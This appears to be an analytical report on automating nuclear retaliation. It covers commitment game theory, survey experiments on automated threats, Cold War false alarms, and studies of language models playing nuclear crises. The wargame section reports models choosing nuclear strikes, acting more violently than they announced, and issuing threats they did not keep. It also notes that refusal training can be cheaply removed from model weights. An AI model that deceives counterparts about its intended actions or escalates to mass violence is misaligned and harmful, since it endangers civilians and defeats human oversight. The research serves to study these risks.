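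Game theorists treat delegates as commitment devices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on commitments in games, describes an agent with an "irreversible instruction to play strategy X" as a device that commits the player to X. The commitment comes from the instruction, so an agent told to use its judgement, whether an officer or a computer, doesn't commit the player to anything.

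A trained model is as fixed as a written rule if its engineers stop training it and it runs without randomness, since the same inputs will then always produce the same output. But nobody can list those outputs in advance for every situation that might arise, so the owner can't tell an enemy exactly what would trigger a launch.

Developers also cannot simply train the model to behave as the rule would. Patell and Guest say that making AI systems reliably refuse certain kinds of request is an unsolved technical problem, and that users have often obtained behaviour that developers tried to prevent. A retaliation system would have to reliably carry out an action rather than refuse one, but there would be the same gap between what developers intend and what the system does. Schwartz and Horowitz add that machine-learning systems are especially opaque, so they may make errors that a rule-based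 system would be less likely to make.

A machine that judges whether to retaliate might still deter an attack. In the game, a chance of retaliation above 4.8% was enough to deter the attacker, and a model that retaliated in a third of its tests would be well above that. This is closer to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance than to his burned bridge. But the model's owner may not be able to tell the enemy the odds, as it could with a randomizing device, because test results may be a poor guide to how a model would behave in a real nuclear war.

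If a model weighs messages, an attacker can also try to persuade it, for example by sending assurances that the strike was limited, accidental or already over.

A fixed launch rule that relied on a learned model's warnings would bind its owner to retaliate against whatever the model classified as an attack.

### The secret doomsday machine

According to Reiter, Schelling advised Stanley Kubrick on the script of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will make the Earth uninhabitable if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine starts automatically and nobody can stop it, which Strangelove, the US president's scientific adviser, considers essential to its purpose. He points out that keeping the machine secret defeats that purpose, but the Soviet leader had planned to announce it the following Monday, and an American general has already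 sent his bombers.

The Soviet Union also kept its real system, Perimeter, secret. Economists have studied a commercial version of this problem. A firm's owner might try to frighten competitors by paying a manager to be aggressive. If competitors can see the manager's contract, they may give way. Katz (1991) asked in *Game-Playing Agents* whether the contract would have the same effect if competitors couldn't see it.

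His answer was no, under two assumptions. Everyone must know that some contract can solve the ordinary problems between an owner and a manager, such as getting the manager to work hard and sharing risk. The owner and manager must also have the same preferences about income and effort. A hidden contract then produces the same Nash equilibria as having no manager at all. (A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.) Competitors can't react to terms they can't see, so the owner gains nothing by writing terms to frighten them and might as well have the manager do what the owner would have done.

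The same reasoning counts especially strongly against a secret retaliation machine. Suppose owning the machine lowers the defender's result by 1, counting both money and the risk of accidents. The defender's results are then as follows.

| | Attacker stays at home | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret machine | −1 | −101 |
| No machine | 0 | −5 |

The defender is better off without the machine whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out, so it assumes there is no machine and attacks. Announcing a machine doesn't help if the defender can lie without penalty, because a defender who can deter an attack by claiming to have one would rather make the claim without building it.

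Secrecy would do less damage if the machine cost nothing to own. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) reports later work by Koçkesen and Ok on games in which one side moves after seeing what the other has done. In such games, a hidden contract can sometimes support a threat that its owner would not otherwise carry out. An attacker who expected a free machine would not attack, so the defender would have no reason to remove it. But an attacker who expected no machine would attack, and the defender would then be glad not to have one. The hidden machine does not determine which of these the attacker expects.

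These results also assume that nobody can change the contract once the game has started. Gerratana and Koçkesen show why this matters with a small bargaining game. One player makes an offer worth either 1 or 3 to the other, who can accept or refuse. Without a contract, she would accept even the low offer, so that is what she gets. She therefore signs a contract promising a third person a fee that falls by 1 if she refuses the offer. Refusing the low offer now leaves her no worse off than accepting it, so she can refuse, and if the first player expects her to, he will make the high offer.

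If a low offer came anyway, she and the third person could cancel the contract, accept the offer and share the 1 they would otherwise lose. They will do this if both know that the offer was low, so the contract is useless as a threat. It can still work if the third person can't see which offer she received. He may then suspect that she has the high offer and is trying to cheat him out of part of his fee, so he refuses to change anything. In another example with different payoffs, the contract fails even when he can't see the offer.

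Pre-delegation has the same weakness. A president who can still reach her officers after an attack can cancel their orders, and if they agree that retaliation is pointless, nothing forces them to carry it out. The orders bind when the attack has cut communications, or when the officers have reason to distrust an order to stand down. Overriding a machine has the same effect as cancelling the contract, but needs nobody else's consent.

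Katz thought his assumptions would typically fail. Terms that an owner puts into a contract for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the manager, can then commit the manager as a side effect. Similarly, a state might want an automatic system for reasons unrelated to making threats, such as fear that a first strike would kill its leaders. If those reasons made the system worth more than 1 to the defender, the defender would no longer be better off without it in peacetime, and an attacker might reasonably suspect, even without evidence, that the system exists.

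### Commitments that an enemy sees imperfectly

Intelligence about an enemy's weapons is useful but imperfect. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that when one player commits to a move, the commitment loses all its value if the other player has even a tiny chance of observing it incorrectly.

The deterrence game shows why. The defender decides whether to install the machine, again at a cost of 1, and the attacker receives a report that is right 99% of the time. Suppose the attacker is certain that the defender will install it. The attacker will then dismiss a report of no machine as an error and not attack. But the defender could then leave the machine out, save 1 and be just as safe, so the attacker has no good reason to be certain. Now suppose the attacker is certain that there is no machine. It will dismiss any report of one as an error and attack. The defender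 is then better off without a machine, so only this second expectation is consistent with what the defender would choose.

The argument assumes that neither side leaves its choice to chance, and that the attacker may receive either report whether or not the machine exists. If the attacker had evidence that only a real machine could produce, it couldn't dismiss that evidence as an error.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding random choices. Once players can randomise, his game always has another equilibrium, which gives the first player almost what it would get under perfect observation when the error is small. In this equilibrium of the deterrence game, the defender installs the machine about 83% of the time. The attacker stays at home after a report of a machine and attacks about 25% of the time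 after a report of none. Because the attacker is unsure whether the machine has been installed, it has a reason to pay attention to the report. The defender loses about 1.25 on average, compared with 1 if the attacker could see perfectly and 5 if there were no machine.

This works only if the attacker's intelligence is very good. With these payoffs, the better equilibrium disappears once reports are wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. When a report misses a real machine, the attacker may attack, and the machine then makes the defender lose 100. If the attacker's reports were wrong one time in twenty, the defender would be no better off than if the attacker had no reports. A commitment to a milder punishment would still work with much less accurate intelligence.

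Bagwell's outcome also remains an equilibrium alongside the better one, so evidence is needed to show which one people would reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to one of Bagwell's examples, each with a different quality of signal. It found no support for his prediction among experienced players. That is encouraging for commitment in general, but people can't gain the same kind of experience with nuclear attacks.

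In a more recent model, the player who moves second can choose how much to spend on finding out what the first has done. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, proves that this game has an equilibrium, again with random choices, that fully preserves the value of commitment. His model concerns contests rather than deterrence, but the assumption fits espionage well, because a government can decide how much to spend on intelligence before it risks its cities.

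### Proving what software will do

Schelling's burned bridge is easy to check because the enemy can see that it is gone, and the army can't rebuild it overnight. But a computer program can look right to an inspector without binding its owner. The owner could show the inspector one program and run another, run the right program without connecting it to any missiles, or connect everything for the visit and switch it off the next morning.

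Patell and Guest divide proving restraint into two claims. A rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't threaten its survival, and that there are no other powerful systems it doesn't know about. Proving the second claim might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Even an accurate inspection of a known system would soon be out of date, because anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. So the owner would also have to prove that nobody had changed the model since the inspection.

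The owner of a retaliation machine will have the most trouble proving that it has no override, because showing an adversary the computer, cable and missile doesn't rule out a hidden switch. A state that wants to prove that people control its weapons has a similar problem, because it has to rule out hidden automation.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think states are highly unlikely to share the source code of a launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. An enemy that learned which sensors the system relied on could try to disable them first, or plan an attack that stayed just below the launch threshold. Game theorists have studied players that can read each other's programs, but nuclear rivals have strong reasons to hide theirs.

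### Announcements, tests, leaks and ambiguity

A leader could announce that the machine exists and is running. If the announcement later proves false, her reputation will suffer and others will doubt her next announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz note that such penalties exist to some extent even in autocracies, and that private messages to the target can also add credibility.

This brings back the audience costs that the machine was supposed to replace, but they can be much smaller. A leader would retaliate in person only if the penalty for backing down exceeded 95. She would build the machine instead of bluffing as long as the expected penalty for lying exceeded 1, which is what she loses by owning it. If a bluff has a one in five chance of being exposed, a penalty above 5 is enough, and she would already lose 5 from the attack that exposure would invite. So reputation can support a claim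 about a machine better than it can support a promise to retaliate, provided that bluffs have a reasonable chance of being exposed.

A state might also help its case by letting foreign observers watch a test in which the system launches an unarmed missile in response to simulated explosions. A test is harder to fake than a speech, and it would show that the system can work, but not that anyone had left it on or that it lacked an override.

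An adversary may also learn about the machine from spies or intercepted messages. Such evidence can be more persuasive than an announcement because the owner doesn't seem to have chosen to release it, though an owner who understands this may stage a leak. A real leak could also reveal that the machine is a bluff.

Patell and Guest don't expect any single measure to prove restraint, but think several together might be enough, particularly if rivals were already unsure about American intentions. A deterrent threat may need even less proof, since a small chance that the machine is real can deter an attacker with little to gain.

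Schwartz and Horowitz therefore suggest that a state might neither confirm nor deny having the machine, just as the United States is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would defend Taiwan. This would reduce both the damage to the state's reputation and the risk of escalation.

Ambiguity works only if the adversary has some reason to think the machine might exist. Schwartz and Horowitz believe that recent progress in AI makes such a machine technically plausible, although a simple rule-based system never required it. They put more weight on motive. A claim to have the machine is easier to believe from a government that is losing a war badly enough to gamble, or from an autocrat known not to trust his own officers. The United States, which has publicly promised to keep a human in the loop, would find it harder to make anyone suspect it had one.

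## Experiments on automated threats and machine decision-makers

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats on people who might one day receive them. They asked two samples of the British public and a group of members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine a war in which Vladimir Putin either kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself or gave it to a computer.

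### A Russian threat over Estonia

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe as soon as the alliance attacks the invading troops with missiles or strike aircraft. Carrying out the threat would mean starting a nuclear war to protect a conquest. The commitment problem is clearest for this kind of threat, and many scholars doubt that it can work at all.

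Some respondents read that "Ultimately, Putin would make the final decision whether or not to use nuclear weapons." Others read that Putin had also announced a fully automated response. Russian artificial intelligence would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

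Schwartz and Horowitz preregistered six hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. They expected the automated threat to make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line, to make people more willing to back down, and to make an accidental launch seem more likely. They also expected it to backfire on Russia by making the country seem more threatening, raising support for military spending, and lowering support for nuclear disarmament. They tested the first three hypotheses in all three studies.

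| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 adults, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% for both threats |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | In the expected direction, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
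| An accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

In Study 1, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human one. But between 42% and 47% still supported using missiles or aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that these people felt bound by NATO's promise to defend Estonia or thought Putin was bluffing. Even someone who took the threat seriously could have reason to support action. In the deterrence game, an attacker that expected to lose 50 by waiting held back only if it saw at least a 52% chance of retaliation. Similarly, someone who thought abandoning Estonia would wreck the alliance might accept a 39% risk.

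The backlash did not appear in Study 1, where automation made no significant difference to how threatening Russia seemed or to views on military spending and disarmament. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the same research, also reports a third condition in which Russia made only an ambiguous threat. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated threat increased hostility to Russia on all three measures. Most of the backlash therefore seems to come from threatening nuclear use openly, and a leader who is already doing that may provoke little further backlash by automating the threat.

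### Fear of accidents can cancel the gain

Expected accidents rose by over 13 points, about as much as credibility did. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents could help the coercer, because a frightened target may back down. In the game, however, it has the opposite effect, because the attacker considers how much more dangerous it is to attack than to stay at home.

Let *a* be the chance that the machine fires unprovoked. Staying at home then lowers the attacker's average payoff by 100*a*, so the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises from 5/105 to (5 + 100*a*)/105. If *a* rises by 13 points, the required chance rises by 12.4 points. The automated threat added 12.3 points to the perceived chance of nuclear use after the line is crossed. On these averages, a respondent who reasoned like the attacker in the game would be no more willing to back down than before.

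Respondents in Study 1 were more willing to back down. They may have assumed that doing so would end the crisis and that Russia would then switch the machine off, which would also remove the risk of an accident. Or they may simply have been reacting to the more frightening story. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the MPs' answers are puzzling

In Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. This made the two threats more alike. The effect on credibility remained, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

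The MPs read the same wording as in Study 2. Because there were only 117 of them, each read both versions, in random order. Their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower under the automated threat, yet they thought nuclear use equally likely in both cases. This does not fit the theory that a machine makes people back down because it makes the threat more believable, a link that statistical analysis of Study 1 had supported.

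One of the two explanations Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. The researchers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving might bring an eternal loss. The harm from backing down is limited, but the harm from a nuclear war might not be.

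But the attacker's average result in the game is 5 − 105*r*, which depends only on its average estimate of the chance of retaliation, *r*. An estimate of 39% therefore deters it equally whether it is confident or unsure of that figure. Uncertainty would deter the MPs more only if they disliked not knowing the odds, as many people do. The comparison with Pascal also implies too much deterrence, because if nuclear war counted as an infinite loss, a 39% chance of it would make everyone back down from the human threat as well.

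The other explanation is that the MPs thought giving way to an unprecedented machine would be easier to explain to voters than giving way to another threat from Putin. This resembles Johnson's point that a state loses less prestige by giving way to a danger outside both sides' control. If this explanation is right, the machine helps the coercer by giving the target an excuse, even if the target is no more afraid. Nobody has tested either explanation. With so few MPs, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few points in credibility.

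### How much the survey can support

The survey assumes observability by having intelligence agencies vouch for the machine. The results therefore show roughly what automation could achieve if the adversary had no doubt that the machine was on. Schwartz and Horowitz say they wanted to compare strong forms of both threats, and they leave the effect of doubt to later research.

The two versions also have different triggers. Putin's general threat concerns NATO *using* missiles or strike aircraft, whereas the machine in the automated version reacts to the *deployment* of strike aircraft. Some respondents may have found the automated threat more credible because of this lower threshold.

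Public opinion matters here to the extent that leaders follow it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally reacted as the public did. However, the MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study did not react as the public did on credibility.

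The largest gap is that every respondent was a potential target of the threat, and none had to decide whether to build the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz infer that states may have an incentive to automate, though they add that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest this incentive is somewhat limited. Even a strong incentive would have to outweigh a leader's fear of losing control, which the survey did not measure.

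### Language models playing nuclear crises

The computer in the Estonia scenario follows a rule Putin has announced. If a state instead let a language model judge when to launch, the credibility of its threat would depend on how such models tend to behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15% chance that an accident would change a model's choice to a more violent one, and only that model would know the change was accidental.

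At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These counts may overstate actual use because they include every action that Payne ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats to destroy the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated a less severe choice.

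GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its announcements 75% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude's announcements were reliable at low levels of violence, but when it chose more serious nuclear options, 60 to 70% of its actions went further than announced. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced.

GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") that Payne counted, and he reports that it consistently failed to back them up. Opponents reduced their level of violence on the next turn after only 27% of all conditional threats. That figure may understate how often the threats worked, because Payne's measure counts a threat as a failure if the opponent keeps its violence at the same level, even when the threat was only meant to deter escalation.

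GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with a time limit. In one of these eight, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. On the next turn GPT-5.2 ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Either way, GPT-5.2's record would have badly misled an opponent that had studied it about what it would do.

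No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules make it less surprising. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario, Payne also told the models that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The games show that these models will escalate when escalation wins, but they are weaker evidence of what a model would do if its instructions gave weight to civilian lives.

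The first studies of this kind used simpler games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented nations, using models that are now long out of date. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Few studies in the field include a human comparison, and without one it is hard to judge whether a given rate of nuclear use is high.

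### The same model under different questions

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine language models on a single decision: whether to launch a nuclear strike. The models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed a win, and the opponent could not retaliate. When the country was certain to win without launching, four of the nine models still launched in every run with an English prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When the country was about to lose, Opus launched in 90% of runs.

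Translating the prompt into Japanese lowered Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero in the version where victory was certain. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Telling Sonnet to reason in the language of the prompt therefore more than doubled its launch rate from the original 40%, although the instruction had nothing to do with strategy.

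Translation made little difference to the models that nearly always launched, so a government could choose a model whose decision was more predictable. But that predictability was observed in a game where launching carried no penalty.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and the researchers inserted real countries as the decision-makers. They asked eight models every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

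Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, but nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged across models, the combined share was 31% when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, because countries' real nuclear doctrines differ.

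The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this instability comes from the test, in which the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and ran the models with a setting that makes their output partly random. A state could get more consistent answers by turning that randomness down, but those answers might still depend on how the question was worded.

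GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much the design matters.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one question about a crisis, five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: games without a deadline | 17% of games (including threats against cities) |
| Payne: games with a deadline | 100% of games (including threats against cities) |
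| Touchent: launching wins and the enemy can't retaliate, English prompt | 100% of runs |

Some of this spread arises because one study counts games and another counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it at least once. The counting method doesn't explain the large difference between Payne's games with and without a deadline, because Payne counted both the same way.

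Depending on the question, the same model can look like a machine that would always launch nuclear weapons or like one that safety training has made harmless. These results count against both of these common pictures of a machine in charge of nuclear weapons. They also point to a practical problem for a state trying to make a threat, which couldn't give its adversary a figure for the chance of retaliation without also specifying the instructions, the language and the situation. The adversary partly controls the situation.

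None of the three studies isolates the decision at the centre of the commitment problem. To test it, researchers would have to tell a model that its country has already been destroyed, that retaliating would save nobody, and that its government had promised to retaliate. In Payne's games a nuclear strike could win territory, and in Touchent's it won the game outright, so launches in those games don't show whether a model would launch with nothing left to win.

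### People who program a machine in advance

A leader who switches on a retaliation machine decides in advance how to respond to an attack. In experiments in other settings, Celso de Melo and colleagues reported in 2019, people who instructed a machine in advance cooperated more in some games than people who acted for themselves in the moment.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports a similar result from a game in which group members contribute to a common effort to avoid a shared risk. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated their moves to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

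That mistake matters for threats because deterrence depends on what the adversary expects the machine to do. People have misjudged artificial agents even in a simple game with modest stakes. They also tend to cooperate less with a machine than with a person, which researchers call the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that language models could avoid this penalty by behaving fairly, but not by behaving selfishly or altruistically. Acting through a machine is therefore different from facing one, and a nuclear threat involves both, because the owner acts through the machine and the target faces it.

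People will also program a machine to act against their own interests. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked participants to instruct their own self-driving car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, although the perceived risk of injury affected the choice. Some of them might have swerved the other way if they had been driving. In that case, the program would have held them to a decision they preferred in advance but would have abandoned at the time, much as a retaliation machine is supposed to bind a leader.

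The car's program saves more people than it harms, and contributing to a common effort helps the group, but a retaliation machine would kill people after the attack it was meant to prevent had already happened. If programming in advance makes people more cooperative, a leader might write a milder launch rule than deterrence theory recommends, or none at all. A more direct test would let one player pay to install an automatic punishment that hurts both sides, with some chance of misfiring, and record how often people buy it.

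## False alarms and the loss of the last human check

A leader who might hold back from retaliating after a real attack might also hold back after a false alarm, and automation removes that restraint in both cases. Whether a state should accept this depends on how often warning systems report attacks that aren't happening and how reliably people catch those errors. The Cold War provides some evidence on both.

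### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. Wright (2015) explains in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would be expected to appear.

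Accounts of the next few minutes differ. In some, officers calmly checked the system, while others describe panic, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* has bombers poised on the runways. According to a popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Air Marshal Slemon at NORAD asked where Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their own leader. In all these versions, NORAD's officers settled the matter before anyone had to decide whether to launch.

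The 99.9% figure, whatever it measured, can't have accounted for the Moon, because nobody had considered it when specifying how the system should behave (Borning, 1987, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*). Engineers fixed the problem within weeks of learning about it.

### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed an all-out Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the attack appeared at several command centres at once, so it didn't look like a local glitch.

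The false alarm looked realistic because it came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was using the software to test its computers when the simulation somehow reached the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliating, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

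Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training tape for a real attack. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so only someone who can look beyond the data will realise that it is false. This is true of a perfect simulation, but the one in 1979 apparently didn't reach the satellites' own data, since the alarm ended because the satellites had detected nothing. A program that compared the display with the original sensor readings might have detected the mismatch too.

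### A faulty chip, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers phoned NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles. SAC still ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, and about 100 B-52 bombers prepared to take off.

*False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's count was 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly landed. Officers called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of alarm, and the Pacific command's airborne headquarters took off from Hawaii. SAC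 stood down after 33 minutes.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists three reasons why officers disbelieved the screens within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks.

A 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so nobody there could see what the recipients were getting.

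Engineers then installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. It did on 6 June, but the program failed to identify it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Officers at NORAD immediately reported that they had no confidence in the displays.

One false alarm from these months came much closer to a launch decision. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told his aide Robert Gates that a military assistant had woken him at three in the morning to report the launch of about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from phoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. Kimball (2019) dates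 the call to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, since the alarm that night began before 3 a.m. and a chip that turned zeros into twos might have produced the count of 2,200.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. They noted that there had never been a missile attack conference, the highest level of alarm, which brings in the president. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later testified that the false warnings of this period had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is a reaction, but several people must still decide before it attacks anything. Brown told Carter that the situation was very serious and that he relied on "human safeguards". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises,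 thought this too complacent. He argued that if the Soviets had been testing missiles at that moment, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous.

### Petrov's report, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker outside Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system, and that the ground radars had confirmed nothing. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

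Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations rejected this in 2006, arguing that no one person could have started or prevented such a war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several sources, including radar. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack had begun and had a couple of minutes to decide.

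Accounts differ on whether Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before launching. According to Borning, radar can detect a missile by about halfway through its half-hour flight. If Petrov had called the warning genuine, the leaders might have had satellite reports of an attack and nothing to contradict them for up to fifteen minutes. If they had waited longer, empty radar screens would have shown the error without him. So Petrov was decisive only if they would have launched on satellite data alone, and nobody can now know whether they would have.

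His reasoning wasn't foolproof either, because Soviet planners feared a small, sudden strike on their leadership, which might well have begun with only a few missiles.

### What an automatic rule would have done

A system that launched whenever SAC's display showed an attack would have fired during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A rule that required both satellites and radar to detect an attack would have prevented a launch in 1980 and 1983, and probably in 1979. That rule could not have been used in 1960 because there were no warning satellites.

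A rule that waited for nuclear explosions on home territory should have ignored all four alarms. These cases are therefore stronger evidence against automatic launch on warning than against a machine that retaliates only after an attack has landed. But a false alarm could trigger the second kind too. On 3 June the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having landed, which would have met the launch condition of a computer that took its count of explosions from that message.

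But waiting for explosions is riskiest for states that doubt their second-strike capability, and these are also the states Horowitz expects to automate dangerously.

### How many mistakes a machine can afford

Invented numbers can illustrate how rare accidental launches must be for a retaliation machine to benefit the defender. As in the attack game, the defender loses 5 by yielding to an attack and 100 in a nuclear war. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of an attack to which the defender would yield, and that the machine removes this danger completely. It then prevents an expected loss of 0.5 a year (10% of 5). If it also adds a yearly chance *p* of an accidental launch that starts a nuclear war, it adds an expected loss of 100*p* a year. The machine therefore benefits the defender only if *p* is below 0.5%.

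If the chance of an accidental launch is 0.5% a year, or about one every 200 years, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

If the attack would cause a loss of 100, the limit rises to 10% a year. In general, the limit is the amount by which the machine reduces the chance of attack, times the loss from the attack, divided by 100.

| Cost of the attack | Yearly chance of attack that the machine removes | Highest acceptable yearly chance of accidental launch | Chance of at least one accident in 50 years at that limit |
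|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

The third row describes a country that already expects destruction about once a decade, which is why it seems to allow so much error. The fourth is closer to the position of a large nuclear power. An all-out attack on such a power would be catastrophic but is already unlikely, so automation can reduce the danger only slightly. Threats of retaliation most need strengthening against limited attacks, but the margin for error there is narrow. The case for automation is strongest for a state that faces a serious yearly risk of destruction and can't deter an attack with human-run forces.

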